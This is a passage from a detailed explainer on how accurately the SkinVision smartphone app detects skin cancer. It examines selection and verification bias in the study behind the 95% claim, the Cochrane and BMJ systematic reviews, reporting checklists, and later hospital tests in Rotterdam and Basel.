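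The 80% is almost no evidence of how well the app detects melanoma. Only three of the 35 lesions were melanomas, one of them in situ, and the original algorithm flagged one of the three. The rest were 16 basal cell carcinomas, three squamous cell carcinomas, eight actinic keratoses and five cases of Bowen's disease, an early squamous cell carcinoma confined to the outermost layer of skin. An app that missed all three melanomas and flagged the other 32 lesions would have scored 91%.

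Thissen and colleagues kept every test photograph in the analysis, whatever its quality, to imitate real use, which made this study better in that respect than the one in Munich. But its reference standard was weaker, because only 38% of the lesions had histology, and for the others the researchers relied on a clinical diagnosis without follow-up.

Thissen and colleagues also ran the recalibrated algorithm on the Munich photographs. It flagged 23 of the 26 analysed melanomas, a sensitivity of 88%, and its specificity was 79%. Freeman and colleagues used these two figures in their example of 1,000 adults. Both figures therefore reflect the exclusions made in the Munich study.

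### How the 2018 algorithm rates a photograph

The jump to 95% came with a change of method. Udrea, Mitra and colleagues, in *Accuracy of a smartphone application for triage of skin lesions*, published online in 2019 and in print in 2020, describe an algorithm that works in four steps:

1. It outlines the lesion. Earlier versions picked a brightness threshold to separate lesion from skin, an approach that suits a dark mole better than a pink patch. The new version uses a conditional adversarial network, which is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One draws outlines, the other learns to tell them from correct ones, and the first improves until its outlines pass. The researchers trained it on 5,000 images, half of them of non-pigmented lesions.
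2. It removes distractions. The software paints over hairs and freckles around the lesion, using the surrounding skin as a guide.
3. It measures the lesion. The result is 24 numbers that describe colour, texture and shape.
4. It rates the lesion. A support vector machine treats the 24 numbers as the coordinates of a point and applies a boundary, which may be curved, between high-risk and low-risk points.

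The researchers trained the rating step on 131,873 photographs from 31,449 users. Dermatologists had rated half of the photographs high risk and half low risk. These ratings were judgments of the images, and most of the lesions had no histology, so the algorithm learned to predict how a dermatologist would rate a photograph. A melanoma that looked harmless to the dermatologist went into the training set as a low-risk lesion.

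Udrea and colleagues then searched for the settings that gave the highest sensitivity while keeping specificity at 80% or more. This helps explain why the app's published specificity hardly changed while its sensitivity rose. On new photographs, specificity was 78.3%, slightly below the target.

The release behind the 95% figure is harder to identify. Version 5 went on sale in January 2018, but the training photographs run to August of that year, so the tested algorithm must be a later update. De Carvalho dates it to October 2018 and notes that the company regularly retrains the classifier. The neural network in the Dutch insurer's 2019 version apparently had yet another design.

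### Where the 285 cancers came from

Udrea and colleagues measured sensitivity on 285 lesions with histology, drawn from three sources.

| Source | Lesions | Flagged as high risk | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich study | 40 melanomas | 37 | 92.5% |
| Eindhoven study | 8 melanomas, 147 other cancers and precursors | 151 | 97.4% |
| App users | 90 melanomas | 83 | 92.2% |
| All | 285 | 271 | 95.1% |

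SkinVision detected 128 of 138 melanomas, a sensitivity of 92.8%. The better-known 95.1% is an average that also includes cancers that are easier to detect, so it depends on how many of those the researchers included. All of the easier cancers came from one hospital.

About two thirds of the lesions (195 of 285) were hospital cases. Doctors had found them suspicious enough to cut out or biopsy, and clinicians had photographed them all with iPhones. This group therefore excluded melanomas that nobody had suspected, and the spectrum effect may have raised the measured sensitivity.

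Reusing old cases let the new analysis count all 40 Munich melanomas, including the 14 excluded from the original study, so the 92.5% has the advantage of not being affected by those exclusions. But the Munich team had taken at least three photographs of each mole, and Udrea and colleagues do not say which one they used. They also left out three basal cell carcinomas from Eindhoven because the images were poor, reasoning that the app would have asked a real user for a new picture. Counting all three as misses would lower the overall sensitivity only to 94.1%.

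At least 120 of the 155 Eindhoven cancers and precursors had been used to calibrate the previous algorithm. The new classifier was trained on users' photographs instead, so it was not tested on its own training examples. But Udrea had worked with the Eindhoven images for years, and a developer who knows a set of images well may choose measurements that happen to suit them.

The 90 melanomas from app users are the most interesting part of the test, since the users had chosen the lesions and taken the pictures themselves. They are also where the selection was strictest. The paper's flowchart starts with 437,531 assessments made from October 2016 onwards:

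- 33,538 had a high-risk rating, and the company messaged all of these users to ask about their diagnosis.
- 400,292 had a low or medium rating. The company messaged only 15,009 of these users, in cases where its dermatologist disagreed with the algorithm.
- 3,701 had no rating because of poor image quality.

All 48,547 messages the company sent followed a warning from either the app or its dermatologist. In about 385,000 other cases, both had been reassuring, and the company did not ask what the lesion turned out to be. Nobody knows how many of those photographs showed a melanoma, but if the rate were one in 2,000, for example, the company's follow-up would have left out about 190 melanomas.

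Few people replied. The company learned the diagnosis of 3,806 lesions, including 354 that users reported as melanomas. Users sent pathology reports for 178 of the melanomas, and the researchers randomly assigned 90 to the test set and 88 to the training set. De Carvalho says the company might message people again if they did not answer, depending on how serious the lesion looked. A melanoma that looked alarming therefore had a better chance of entering the test set than a subtle one, even among those that had triggered a warning.

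A melanoma missed by both the app and the dermatologist was very unlikely to enter the study, but Udrea and colleagues say they included users who contacted customer service, and someone the app had wrongly reassured might well have written to complain. It is unclear from the flowchart how many users did this. Subtracting the 45,079 people who did not respond from the 48,547 messages leaves 3,468 replies, 338 fewer than the 3,806 diagnoses. Since 338 is also the number of lesions with pathology reports, a subtraction error seems more likely than 338 unprompted letters.

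### A worked example of verification bias

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that app users photograph 1,000 melanomas and the app flags 800, so its true sensitivity is 80%. Researchers obtain a definitive diagnosis for 90% of the flagged melanomas but only 5% of the 200 it missed, because people with a low-risk rating rarely see a doctor or report back.

| | Flagged by the app | Not flagged | Total |
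|---|---|---|---|
| All melanomas | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Melanomas with a verified diagnosis | 720 | 10 | 730 |

The researchers know of only 730 melanomas, of which the app flagged 720, so they report a sensitivity of 98.6%. The diagnoses and the arithmetic are correct, but the data omit 190 of the 200 melanomas the app missed. Recruiting ten times as many users would still give 98.6%, only with a narrower confidence interval.

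If the researchers knew both verification rates, they could correct the error by dividing 720 by 90% and 10 by 5%, which gives the original 800 and 200. SkinVision had no comparable figures for the people it did not contact.

The example is more extreme than the real case, because the warnings that led SkinVision to ask for a diagnosis came from the app version in use when the user took the photograph, or from a dermatologist, rather than from the algorithm under test. A second invented example is closer to the real case. The new algorithm again flags 800 of 1,000 melanomas. The old app or a dermatologist had warned users about 720 of those 800, but only 80 of the 200 that the new algorithm misses. If the company asks only the 800 users who had received a warning, and both groups reply at the same rate, the measured sensitivity is 720 out of 800, or 90%, which is still ten points above the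 true 80%.

This bias would be absent only if the old app or the dermatologist had been as likely to flag the melanomas the new algorithm missed as those it detected. That is improbable, because the new algorithm was trained on dermatologists' ratings of users' photographs and would tend to miss the same melanomas as dermatologists. The true sensitivity among users is therefore probably below 92%, but the published data are insufficient to determine by how much.

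### The 6,000 lesions presumed harmless

Udrea and colleagues calculated specificity using 65,747 assessments from the summer of 2018. The company's dermatologists had rated 57,171 of these as low or medium risk from the photograph alone, and the researchers picked 6,000 of those at random. None of the 6,000 had histology, an in-person examination or follow-up. The new algorithm rated 4,698 of them as low risk, which gives the 78.3% specificity.

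Freeman and colleagues object that the 6,000 may include some missed melanomas. A few dozen would barely change the specificity but would matter more for sensitivity, because any that the algorithm also rated low risk should have counted as misses.

A larger distortion arose because the researchers left out the 7,415 lesions that the dermatologists had rated high risk. Most were probably harmless, since about three quarters of the lesions for which users reported a diagnosis were. The harmless ones would also have been those that look most like cancer. Udrea and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that their photographs may have shown the more obvious benign cases.

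If all 7,415 excluded lesions were harmless and the algorithm would have flagged every one, the specificity for all rated lesions would be about 69%. Excluding them may therefore have raised the published figure of 78.3% by several points, but by no more than about nine. There is no similar limit for sensitivity, because nobody knows how many melanomas are missing from the user data.

Another weakness is that sensitivity and specificity were measured on different groups of lesions. The cancers were mostly hospital cases that had already worried a doctor, while the harmless lesions came from photographs that had not worried a dermatologist. Neither group had many difficult cases, such as early melanomas that look ordinary or harmless moles that look dangerous. NICE lists the combination of sources as a strength because it provides a larger dataset. This narrows the confidence interval but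 doesn't correct for the difference in how the researchers chose the two groups.

The user data also excluded lesions on the darkest skin types, on tattooed or broken skin (including ulcers), on mucous membranes, near scars and under nails, so the figures do not apply to those cases.

### How much did the algorithm improve?

Comparing the software versions on the same lesions is the fairest way to separate improvements in the software from the effect of an easier test. The Munich photographs allow part of that comparison.

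| Algorithm | Munich melanomas flagged | Munich harmless moles cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Second fractal version (Maier and colleagues) | 19 of 26 | 98 of 118 |
| Third fractal version (Thissen and colleagues) | 23 of 26 | 93 of 118 |
| Machine learning (Udrea and colleagues) | 37 of 40 | Not reported |

The machine learning version missed three of the 40 melanomas, so it must have flagged at least 23 of the 26 that Maier and colleagues analysed. That is an improvement on the original 19, but may not be one on the third fractal version, which also flagged 23.

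The empty cell in the table is the larger problem, because any algorithm can flag more melanomas if it also flags more harmless moles. Udrea and colleagues had 155 harmless moles from Munich and 76 harmless lesions from Eindhoven, all with histology, but excluded them all from the analysis. They argue that hospital studies contain mainly high-risk lesions and so may be unsuitable for measuring specificity, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict false alarms among ordinary users. But the new algorithm's ratings of those 231 lesions would have shown whether it had become better at telling cancers from harmless lesions or just more likely to flag any lesion in a hospital photograph. This matters most for Eindhoven, where the previous version, without a questionnaire, had cleared only 56% of the harmless test lesions.

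### The objection and the company's defence

DigitalHealth.London's *New study finds SkinVision detects 95% of skin cancer* quoted Udrea calling the app "rigorous and clinically tested". The 95% figure came from 285 selected lesions, but the headline applied it to skin cancer in general.

In March 2020 the journal that had published the paper ran a critical letter by Deeks, Dinnes and Williams, *Sensitivity and specificity of SkinVision are likely to have been overestimated*. All three had also worked on the BMJ review by Freeman and colleagues, published a month earlier, which sets out the case against the 95% figure. Freeman and colleagues object that experts had photographed two thirds of the cancers, in patients referred to a clinic, that users had reported their melanomas only after a warning, and that nobody had confirmed that the 6,000 lesions counted as harmless really were. Matin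 and Dinnes later cited the letter when they wrote that "serious flaws" called the 95% into question.

Udrea and her colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the letter, but their original paper contains a defence. They found that sensitivity for melanoma was nearly the same in users' photographs (92.2%) as in hospital photographs (93.75%), and inferred that pictures taken by untrained people do not necessarily make the app less accurate. But the app or a dermatologist had already flagged the users' melanomas, so these may have been easier to recognise than the hospital ones, which could have hidden a real loss of accuracy.

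Udrea and colleagues also compare the algorithm with dermatologists. In two earlier studies, groups of 21 and 58 dermatologists had average sensitivities of more than 90% and 87%, with specificities of just over 70%. The researchers consider their result comparable but acknowledge that the setups differed. The dermatologists judged different lesions in different images, so the similarity is weak evidence of how they and the app would rank on the same cases.

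A stronger point in the company's favour is that dermatologists checked the algorithm's ratings, so some of the melanomas the algorithm missed would still have led to a warning. The whole service may well have been more sensitive than the algorithm alone. The study did not measure the service's sensitivity, and the same selective follow-up would have made it even harder to measure than the algorithm's, because the company almost never heard about melanomas that the whole service missed.

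The researchers acknowledged several of these limits. They wrote that they could not require users to share a diagnosis, and that they could not calculate the true positive predictive value without complete follow-up. In an interview, *Smart Phone App Uses Machine Learning To Triage Skin Cancers*, they recommended tests in the general population, because people may use an app quite differently outside a clinic. The critics wanted much the same study, but disagreed with the researchers about whether 95% fairly described the app in the meantime.

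SkinVision told NICE that the Munich study had tested an older version of its service and might not reflect current performance. That is fair, but the same applies to the 95%, which a 2018 algorithm achieved. More recently, SkinVision responded to a study from an academic dermatology clinic by citing "sensitivity levels around 90%" and objecting that such clinics see unusually complex cases, which can affect specificity. Udrea and colleagues had left out harmless hospital lesions for a similar reason, yet they took two thirds of their cancers from hospital clinics. When researchers later tested the app prospectively on cancers and harmless lesions in Dutch hospitals, sensitivity was 86.9% and specificity 70.4%, according to *Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App for Skin Cancer Screening* (2022).

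## The Cochrane review of 2018 and the BMJ review of 2020

By 2018 researchers had published enough small tests to review together. Chuchu and colleagues reviewed them for Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews, which search for every study on a question and judge each one by rules set in advance. Fourteen months later Freeman and colleagues published a wider review in the BMJ, a medical journal. Both teams concluded that people could not rely on the algorithm apps. Nine of the second review's ten authors had also worked on the first, so the second does not independently confirm it.

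### How 34,517 records became two studies

The Cochrane team ran one search for a whole series of reviews on diagnosing skin cancer. It covered medical databases, conference proceedings and trial registers up to August 2016 and returned 34,517 records. The team read 1,051 papers in full, of which 16 looked relevant to phone apps. Only two of the 16 qualified: Wolf's test of four apps in Pittsburgh and Maier's test of SkinVision in Munich.

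The main rules for admission were these:

- The app had to be meant for the public and had to work from an ordinary phone photograph, without a magnifying attachment.
- The paper had to give enough data to fill in all four cells of the accuracy table, from true positives to false negatives.
- The study needed at least five melanomas and five lesions that were not melanoma.
- Histology had to confirm every melanoma, and at least half of the harmless lesions needed histology or follow-up. A study could instead compare the app's advice with a clinician's recommendation, but neither of the two admitted studies relied on this.
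- A team developing a new app had to test it on different images from those used to build it.

The minimum of five melanomas, which Chuchu and colleagues admit is arbitrary, ruled out Robson's test of MelApp, which had two. Two other papers were excluded because their training and test images were not separated. Chadwick's test had exactly five melanomas and so met the minimum, but it appears among neither the included nor the excluded studies. The search or the first screening probably missed it. With only 15 images, it would hardly have changed the conclusions.

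*Use of Smartphones for Early Detection of Melanoma*, another systematic review from 2018, had looser inclusion rules and so covered many more studies. It included 12 studies of automated apps, but in seven of them the researchers had run the software on sets of images that were already classified.

The two Cochrane studies supplied 332 lesions with an app rating, including 86 melanomas. The four algorithms had sensitivities from 7% to 73% and specificities from 37% to 94%. The 7% sensitivity and the 94% specificity belong to the same app, so the ranges do not run from the worst app to the best. The 73% sensitivity is SkinVision's result in Munich. The app that sent photographs to a dermatologist had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 30%.

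Chuchu and colleagues did not average the results because there were too few studies and their quality was poor. Adding the algorithms' results together would give a misleading sensitivity of 52% (105 of 203 melanomas). That figure does not describe any of the four apps, and most of the 203 are the same Pittsburgh melanomas counted three times, once for each algorithm. *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Online Artificial Intelligence Application* reports that one review of medical apps did pool the melanoma studies and found a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 84%. Freeman and colleagues criticise what appears to be the same review for mixing validation studies with development studies, in which an app's makers may report its accuracy on the same images they used to build it.

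The Cochrane review is more favorable to apps that forward photographs to a dermatologist, which it says could help people with a suspicious mole get seen promptly, though with more work for doctors. That opinion depends on one app in the Pittsburgh study. Jacqueline Moreau co-wrote both the review and that study, which the review still judged to be at high risk of bias.

Chuchu and colleagues also cite a count of 39 melanoma apps in the app stores in July 2014, of which 18 analysed photographs and nine sent them to a dermatologist. The team found accuracy tests of only five apps. It did not ask developers for unpublished results, so other tests may exist.

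### What the BMJ review added

Freeman and colleagues extended the search to April 2019. They read 80 papers in full, including the 16 from the Cochrane review, and accepted nine studies. The total rose partly because the search ran later and partly because the new review covered all skin cancers and set no minimum number of melanomas. It left out apps that only forward a photograph, excluding the dermatologist-read app from Pittsburgh.

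Six of the nine studies, those by Wolf, Maier, Thissen, Robson, Chadwick and Dorairaj, used histology for at least some lesions. Dorairaj and colleagues (2017) tested an app in Ireland on 32 patients awaiting removal of a pigmented lesion. The app gave no rating for six patients, and nine of the other 26 had a melanoma. Dorairaj told the reviewers that the app's name could not be disclosed, so the result cannot help anyone choose an app.

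The remaining three studies compared SkinVision with experts' advice. *Poor agreement between the automated risk assessment of a smartphone application* (Chung, van der Sande and colleagues, 2019) tested the app on visitors to a skin cancer day in the Netherlands. *Conflicting results between the analysis of skin lesions using a mobile‐phone application* (Nabil, Bergman and Kukutsch, 2017) tested it on patients at a Dutch clinic for pigmented lesions. Ngoo and colleagues (2018) tested it in Australia alongside two other apps, SpotMole and Dr Mole.

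After exclusions, the nine studies analysed an average of 91 lesions each, and Freeman and colleagues did not pool them either. They write in their abstract that three studies with 267 lesions evaluated SkinVision, and that the app "achieved" a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%. Both percentages come from one of the three studies, the Eindhoven test with 108 lesions, but a reader could easily take them for a combined result.

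### Who chose, photographed and diagnosed the lesions

Both teams judged the studies with QUADAS-2, a checklist for research on diagnostic tests. It has four domains: how researchers selected patients, how they carried out the test under study (the index test), how they established the true diagnosis (the reference standard), and what happened to patients between the test and the analysis (flow and timing). Reviewers rate each domain for risk of bias, the chance that the study got the wrong answer for its own patients. They also rate the first three for applicability, or how closely the patients, test and diagnosis match those the review covers, and a study can do well on one rating and badly on the other.

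| Study | Who chose the lesions | Who took the photographs | How researchers checked the rating | Lesions the app could not rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chadwick | Clinicians | Clinicians (archived) | Histology | Excluded in advance, number not reported |
| Wolf | Clinicians | Clinicians (archived) | Histology | 3 to 17 of 188, depending on the algorithm |
| Robson | Not reported | Clinicians | Histology for about half, otherwise a clinician's opinion | 14 of 35 |
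| Dorairaj | Not reported | Clinicians | Histology | 6 of 32 |
| Maier | Clinicians | Clinicians | Histology | 20 of 195, plus 31 with conflicting ratings |
| Thissen | Clinicians | Clinicians | Histology for 38%, otherwise a clinician's opinion | None excluded |
| Chung | Participants | Clinicians | Dermatologist's examination | 90 of 199 |
| Nabil | Patients | Clinicians | Dermatologist's examination | Not reported |
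| Ngoo | Clinicians | Clinicians | Experts' view of ordinary and magnified images | 8 or 10 of 57, depending on the phone |

Only four of the nine studies enrolled patients or lesions consecutively, which prevents researchers from picking convenient cases. Freeman and colleagues rated two of the nine at low risk of bias in patient selection. In eight, the lesions did not resemble those that app users would check, usually because a doctor had already referred the patient or planned to remove the lesion. Wolf's team discarded 202 of the 390 images it considered.

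The BMJ review overstates this problem in one respect. Its abstract says that clinicians rather than smartphone users selected the lesions, and its discussion repeats this for all the studies, but its tables show that participants chose the lesions in the studies by Chung and Nabil. The error matters because these two studies come closest to how people use an app at home.

Chuchu and colleagues rated both of their included studies at low risk of bias for the index test, since knowing the diagnosis cannot influence an algorithm. This was the only domain in which both studies did well. Applicability was a concern because the intended users did not take the photographs with their own phones in any of the nine studies.

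Only Wolf's and Chadwick's studies had a low risk of bias in their reference standard. Five studies relied on an expert's opinion for some or all of the lesions, without histology or follow-up. In five studies, it was unclear whether the person making the final diagnosis already knew the app's rating, which could have influenced a close decision.

In six studies, the researchers dropped lesions from the analysis when the app could not rate them. The share dropped ranged from 1.6% for one of Wolf's algorithms to 45% in Chung's study, even though Chung's team made up to five attempts at each photograph.

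Excluding lesions that an app fails to rate can inflate its measured sensitivity, as Chung's study shows. Among the 90 lesions that SkinVision failed to rate, dermatologists diagnosed nine basal cell carcinomas and one lentigo maligna, a form of melanoma in situ. Among the 109 it did rate, they considered only nine malignant or premalignant. The app flagged six of those nine as high risk, which gives the published sensitivity of 67%. If the ten from the unrated group count as not flagged, sensitivity falls to 32% (six of 19).

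### Why agreement with an expert is weaker evidence than histology

Chung and colleagues enrolled 125 visitors, who each pointed out one or two spots they wanted checked. The app rated each spot, and then a dermatologist who did not know the rating examined it. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.02 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Two thirds of the 45 high-risk ratings went to spots that the dermatologists diagnosed as ordinary moles or seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless warty growths.

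Freeman reports that in Nabil's study, dermatologists thought eight of 151 lesions needed histology. SkinVision rated two of those eight as high risk, a sensitivity of 25% (confidence interval 3% to 65%). Its specificity was 90%. The dermatologists' diagnoses included five melanomas and three basal cell carcinomas, but the final diagnoses are not reported.

These figures measure agreement with a doctor, and a doctor who asks for a biopsy is often only ruling out cancer. Smak Gregoor's team noted that dermatologists remove about eight harmless moles for each melanoma, so an app that disagrees with them about a mole could well be right. Some of Nabil's suspected melanomas may have been harmless, in which case a low-risk rating was correct.

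In Ngoo's study, the extreme case, experts decided that 42 of the 57 lesions warranted an in-person consultation, but histology confirmed only one cancer, a melanoma in situ. If that was the only cancer, a perfect app would have flagged it and nothing else, and its sensitivity measured against the experts' advice would have been one in 42, or about 2%. Some of the lesions left in place may also have been cancers, since nobody examined them under a microscope.

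The opposite error is also possible, because an app and a dermatologist can overlook the same melanoma. Freeman and colleagues therefore treat the three studies only as a measure of agreement and give more weight to studies that used histology. SkinVision's kappa of 0.02 means that its ratings were a poor substitute for a dermatologist's opinion, but it doesn't measure how many cancers the app missed.

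Agreement with a doctor still has some practical value, because an app is supposed to send the right people to a doctor, and a doctor can reasonably judge who needed to come. For future studies, Chuchu and colleagues suggest that a general practitioner examine every lesion the app has rated, without knowing the rating, and that researchers follow the lesions left in place for five years. They also suggest recruiting people at high risk of melanoma, so that a study of manageable size would include enough cancers.

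### Two apps with nearly the same name

The BMJ review, as first published on 10 February 2020, reported a sensitivity of 0% for SkinScan, an app with a CE mark. Outlets including DocWire News repeated the figure, the latter in *AI-Based Smartphone Apps to Assess Moles Are Missing Skin Cancer Diagnoses*. The figure came from Chadwick's 15 images, but the SkinScan that Chadwick tested was the forerunner of SkinVision. The app on sale in 2020 was skinScan, an unrelated product from TeleSkin.

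Freeman and colleagues published a correction 15 days later. They stated that they had found no peer-reviewed study of TeleSkin's app, and they moved Chadwick's result to SkinVision's record, raising its total from two studies and 252 lesions to three studies and 267 lesions. The trade site MobiHealthNews reported that the reviewers apologised to TeleSkin and promised to try to add an unpublished study of its app.

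The mistake was serious for TeleSkin because a leading journal had reported that its product missed every melanoma, when no published study had tested it. The mistake did not affect the review's main conclusion, since a CE-marked app with no published accuracy study is hardly better supported by evidence than one with a bad result from five melanomas. The corrected review still counts six named apps, which is right only if SkinScan and SkinVision count as separate products.

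### How much a flawed design changes measured accuracy

QUADAS-2 identifies flaws but does not say how far each one moves the results. Researchers have estimated this by comparing flawed and sound studies of the same test, using the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

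A test that flags at random has an odds ratio of 1, and a better test has a higher one. If studies with a certain flaw have on average twice the odds ratio of studies without it, the flaw probably makes tests look better than they are.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies of 218 tests. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) did the same with 487 other studies, only one of which had no design deficiencies. The table gives some of their estimates, along with app studies that share each design feature.

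| Design feature | Odds ratio compared with sound studies (95% confidence interval) | App studies with this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Different reference standards for different patients | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.9) | Robson, Thissen |
| Existing records instead of data collected for the study | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2) | Chadwick, Wolf |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) | Chadwick, Ngoo |
| Cut-off chosen after seeing the results | 1.3 (0.8 to 1.9) | Ngoo, for Dr Mole |

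Dr Mole, in the last row, shows its rating as a partly filled bar. Ngoo and colleagues counted a lesion as high risk if the bar was at least 72.5% full. They chose this threshold from the results, because sensitivity and specificity were equal at that point.

Such ratios can be applied to SkinVision's 80% sensitivity and 78% specificity in Eindhoven, where the researchers used histology for some lesions and a clinician's opinion for the rest. The diagnostic odds ratio is about 14. Dividing it by 1.6 and leaving specificity at 78% lowers sensitivity to 71%. Lijmer's team found a larger ratio for the same flaw, 2.2, which would lower sensitivity to about 65%. These are illustrations rather than corrected results, because the ratios are averages across tests ranging from questionnaires to scans, and Rutjes's interval for this flaw includes no effect.

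Some design choices make a test look worse. Rutjes and colleagues found that the odds ratio was about half as high in studies that selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than because of their symptoms. They also warn that a study will underestimate accuracy if it omits clear-cut cases because the reference standard is invasive, as the studies limited to lesions awaiting surgery did. Freeman and colleagues predict that apps will do worse in ordinary use than in the published tests. The evidence supports this fairly well for sensitivity, but specificity could be higher or lower.

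The table does not cover the most conspicuous flaw in the app studies, which is excluding uninterpretable results. Rutjes and colleagues could not estimate its effect because fewer than half of the 487 studies reported what happened to those results.

### Did the reviews judge outdated apps?

Companies can object that the reviews covered outdated algorithms, and they are right about the dates. When the Cochrane review appeared in December 2018, SkinVision had already replaced the algorithm from the Munich study twice. The Eindhoven study in the BMJ review tested a fractal algorithm that the company had abandoned two years earlier in favour of machine learning.

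Freeman and colleagues acknowledged that algorithms change constantly, that a result for one version may not apply to the version on sale, and that the studies did not specify which version they had tested. They presumed that Chung, Nabil and Ngoo had used the original SkinVision algorithm. They thought that apps "might well reach performance levels suited for a screening role in the near future". They also discussed Udrea's study of the newer algorithm, although it came out after their search had ended.

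The objection is a good reason not to quote the 73% or the 7% as the accuracy of an app on sale today, but it is not evidence that the newer app works. Favourable results also go out of date with each update. Many of the faults the reviewers found, such as having clinicians take the photographs, were in the studies rather than the software, so a better algorithm would not remove them.

SkinVision instead told MobiHealthNews that it had helped find more than 40,000 cases of skin cancer and that such facts "prove that the clinical benefits of the service outweigh the risks". Proving that would also require knowing how many cancers the app missed, how many false alarms it raised, and how many of the 40,000 people would have seen a doctor anyway.

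Later tests have corrected some of the faults. Kränke, Efferl and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of a Smartphone-Based Neural Network Application*, used 1,428 lesions that users had photographed themselves, which none of the nine earlier studies had done. But the reference standard was again the opinion of dermatologists. Newer apps also still contradict one another. HCPLive's *Study compares artificial intelligence smartphone applications for skin cancer* describes a test on 64 lesions in which one app flagged 31 as suspicious and another flagged none. All the apps agreed on only six lesions (9.4%).

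### Newer reviews and the STARD-AI checklist

Cochrane does not appear to have updated its review. In May 2026 its public summary, *How accurate are smartphone applications ('apps') for detecting melanoma in adults?*, still gave August 2016 as the end of the search.

The 2024 systematic review *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence* mainly covers devices for doctors but includes three studies of mobile apps. One app had higher sensitivity and specificity on a public set of test images than apps did with patients in the two clinic studies. The reviewers warn that results from such image sets may not hold in real settings. They also write that apps may identify suspicious lesions "more often than not", which would be a very low standard for a cancer test. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, a recent overview for clinicians, still relies on Freeman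 and colleagues when it says that the evidence does not support apps as standalone diagnostic tools.

Reporting standards have moved further. STARD is a list of what a paper on diagnostic accuracy should disclose, and both review teams urged researchers to follow it. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, adapted it for AI with 18 new or modified items, after consulting more than 240 people. Several entries in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* cover facts that the reviewers had struggled to find in the app studies:

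- the devices that captured the images, and the software with its version number
- who is supposed to use the test, and how much expertise they need
- how the researchers handled indeterminate results and missing data
- whether they set the cut-off in advance or explored it afterwards
- whether the data match the mix of disease expected among the intended users
- who funded the study, and any commercial interests

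These rules would have required Dorairaj's team to describe the unnamed app in enough detail for others to repeat the test, and Nabil's team to account for unrated photographs. The rules work only if journals enforce them, and *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* notes that the length of the list may discourage researchers from using it.

A fully reported study can also be poorly designed. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* tells readers not to use STARD to appraise a study's quality and points them to tools such as QUADAS-2. For example, the detailed flowchart in Udrea's paper showed that the company had followed up users selectively, but it could not correct for this.

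## Two hospital tests with different verdicts: Rotterdam and Basel

In 2020 and 2021 two hospital teams tested SkinVision prospectively, enrolling patients and running the app on their skin during the study rather than using old photographs with known diagnoses. The teams' measurements agreed much more closely than their verdicts. Sangers, Reeder and colleagues (2022), who led their study from Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, wrote in *Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App for Skin Cancer Screening* that the app's accuracy was "far from perfect" but "potentially promising". In *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, Jahn, Navarini and colleagues (2022) reported "worrying over-detection" at University Hospital Basel.

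### Rotterdam: one app, three specificities

The Rotterdam team recruited 372 adults (median age 71) with at least one suspicious skin lesion. The app rated each lesion after the clinical diagnosis and before any histology, so its rating could not influence that diagnosis, and the count still included cancers the app missed. By contrast, in the study behind SkinVision's 95% claim, most of the melanomas from users were included only after the app had given a warning.

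Of the 785 lesions, 418 were suspicious and 367 were harmless controls. The reference standard was histology where available and a dermatologist's diagnosis otherwise. The counts below are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

| Lesions | Number | Rated high risk | Rated low risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers and precursors | 275 | 239 | 36 | Sensitivity 86.9% |
| Harmless but suspicious | 143 | 78 | 65 | Specificity 45.5% |
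| Harmless controls | 367 | 73 | 294 | Specificity 80.1% |
| All harmless lesions | 510 | 151 | 359 | Specificity 70.4% |

The app raised a false alarm for one in five controls, but for more than half of the harmless lesions that had looked suspicious. This is the spectrum effect measured within a single study, so differences between research teams or hospitals cannot explain the gap.

Jahn and colleagues quote a third specificity from the Rotterdam data, 32.9% among the lesions with histology, where sensitivity was 89.8%. Doctors tend to send the most worrying lesions for histology, so the harmless lesions in this group looked more like cancer, and specificity fell further.

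The overall specificity of 70.4% depends partly on how many controls the researchers recruited. Controls made up 72% of the harmless lesions. If they had made up half, the same app would have scored about 63%, and if they had made up nine tenths, about 77%. SkinVision's advertised 80.1% "for clearly benign lesions" matches the result for the controls alone. Someone who photographs every mole on their body might expect roughly that figure. Someone checking the one mole that has changed has a better reason to use the app, but should probably expect a lower figure.

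A low-risk rating was not very reassuring for a suspicious lesion either. Of the 101 suspicious lesions the app rated low risk, 36 were cancers or precursors. The share would be much smaller at home, because few of the moles people worry about are cancers or precursors, compared with two thirds of the suspicious lesions in the study.

Erasmus University Rotterdam's *PhD defence T.E. (Tobias) Sangers* (2024), a summary of the lead researcher's thesis, describes the app as "highly sensitive" and adds that it "occasionally gave false alarms". "Occasionally" understates the rate, since the app gave false alarms for 30 per cent of the harmless lesions.

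Different software showed the same pattern. In *Assessment of Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Detect Melanoma* (2019), Phillips, Marsden and colleagues tested an algorithm that reads dermoscopic images, which are magnified and show structures below the skin's surface. According to NICE, when the algorithm was set to catch 95% of melanomas, its specificity on iPhone images was 78.1% for all lesions but 50.6% for those doctors had biopsied.

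The 86.9% sensitivity covers all skin cancers and precursors together, so it is not an estimate for melanoma. The researchers wanted another prospective study, "particularly for suspicious pigmented skin lesions", which include most melanomas. The app rated every lesion in the study in hospital clinics, and the researchers also called for studies among lay users.

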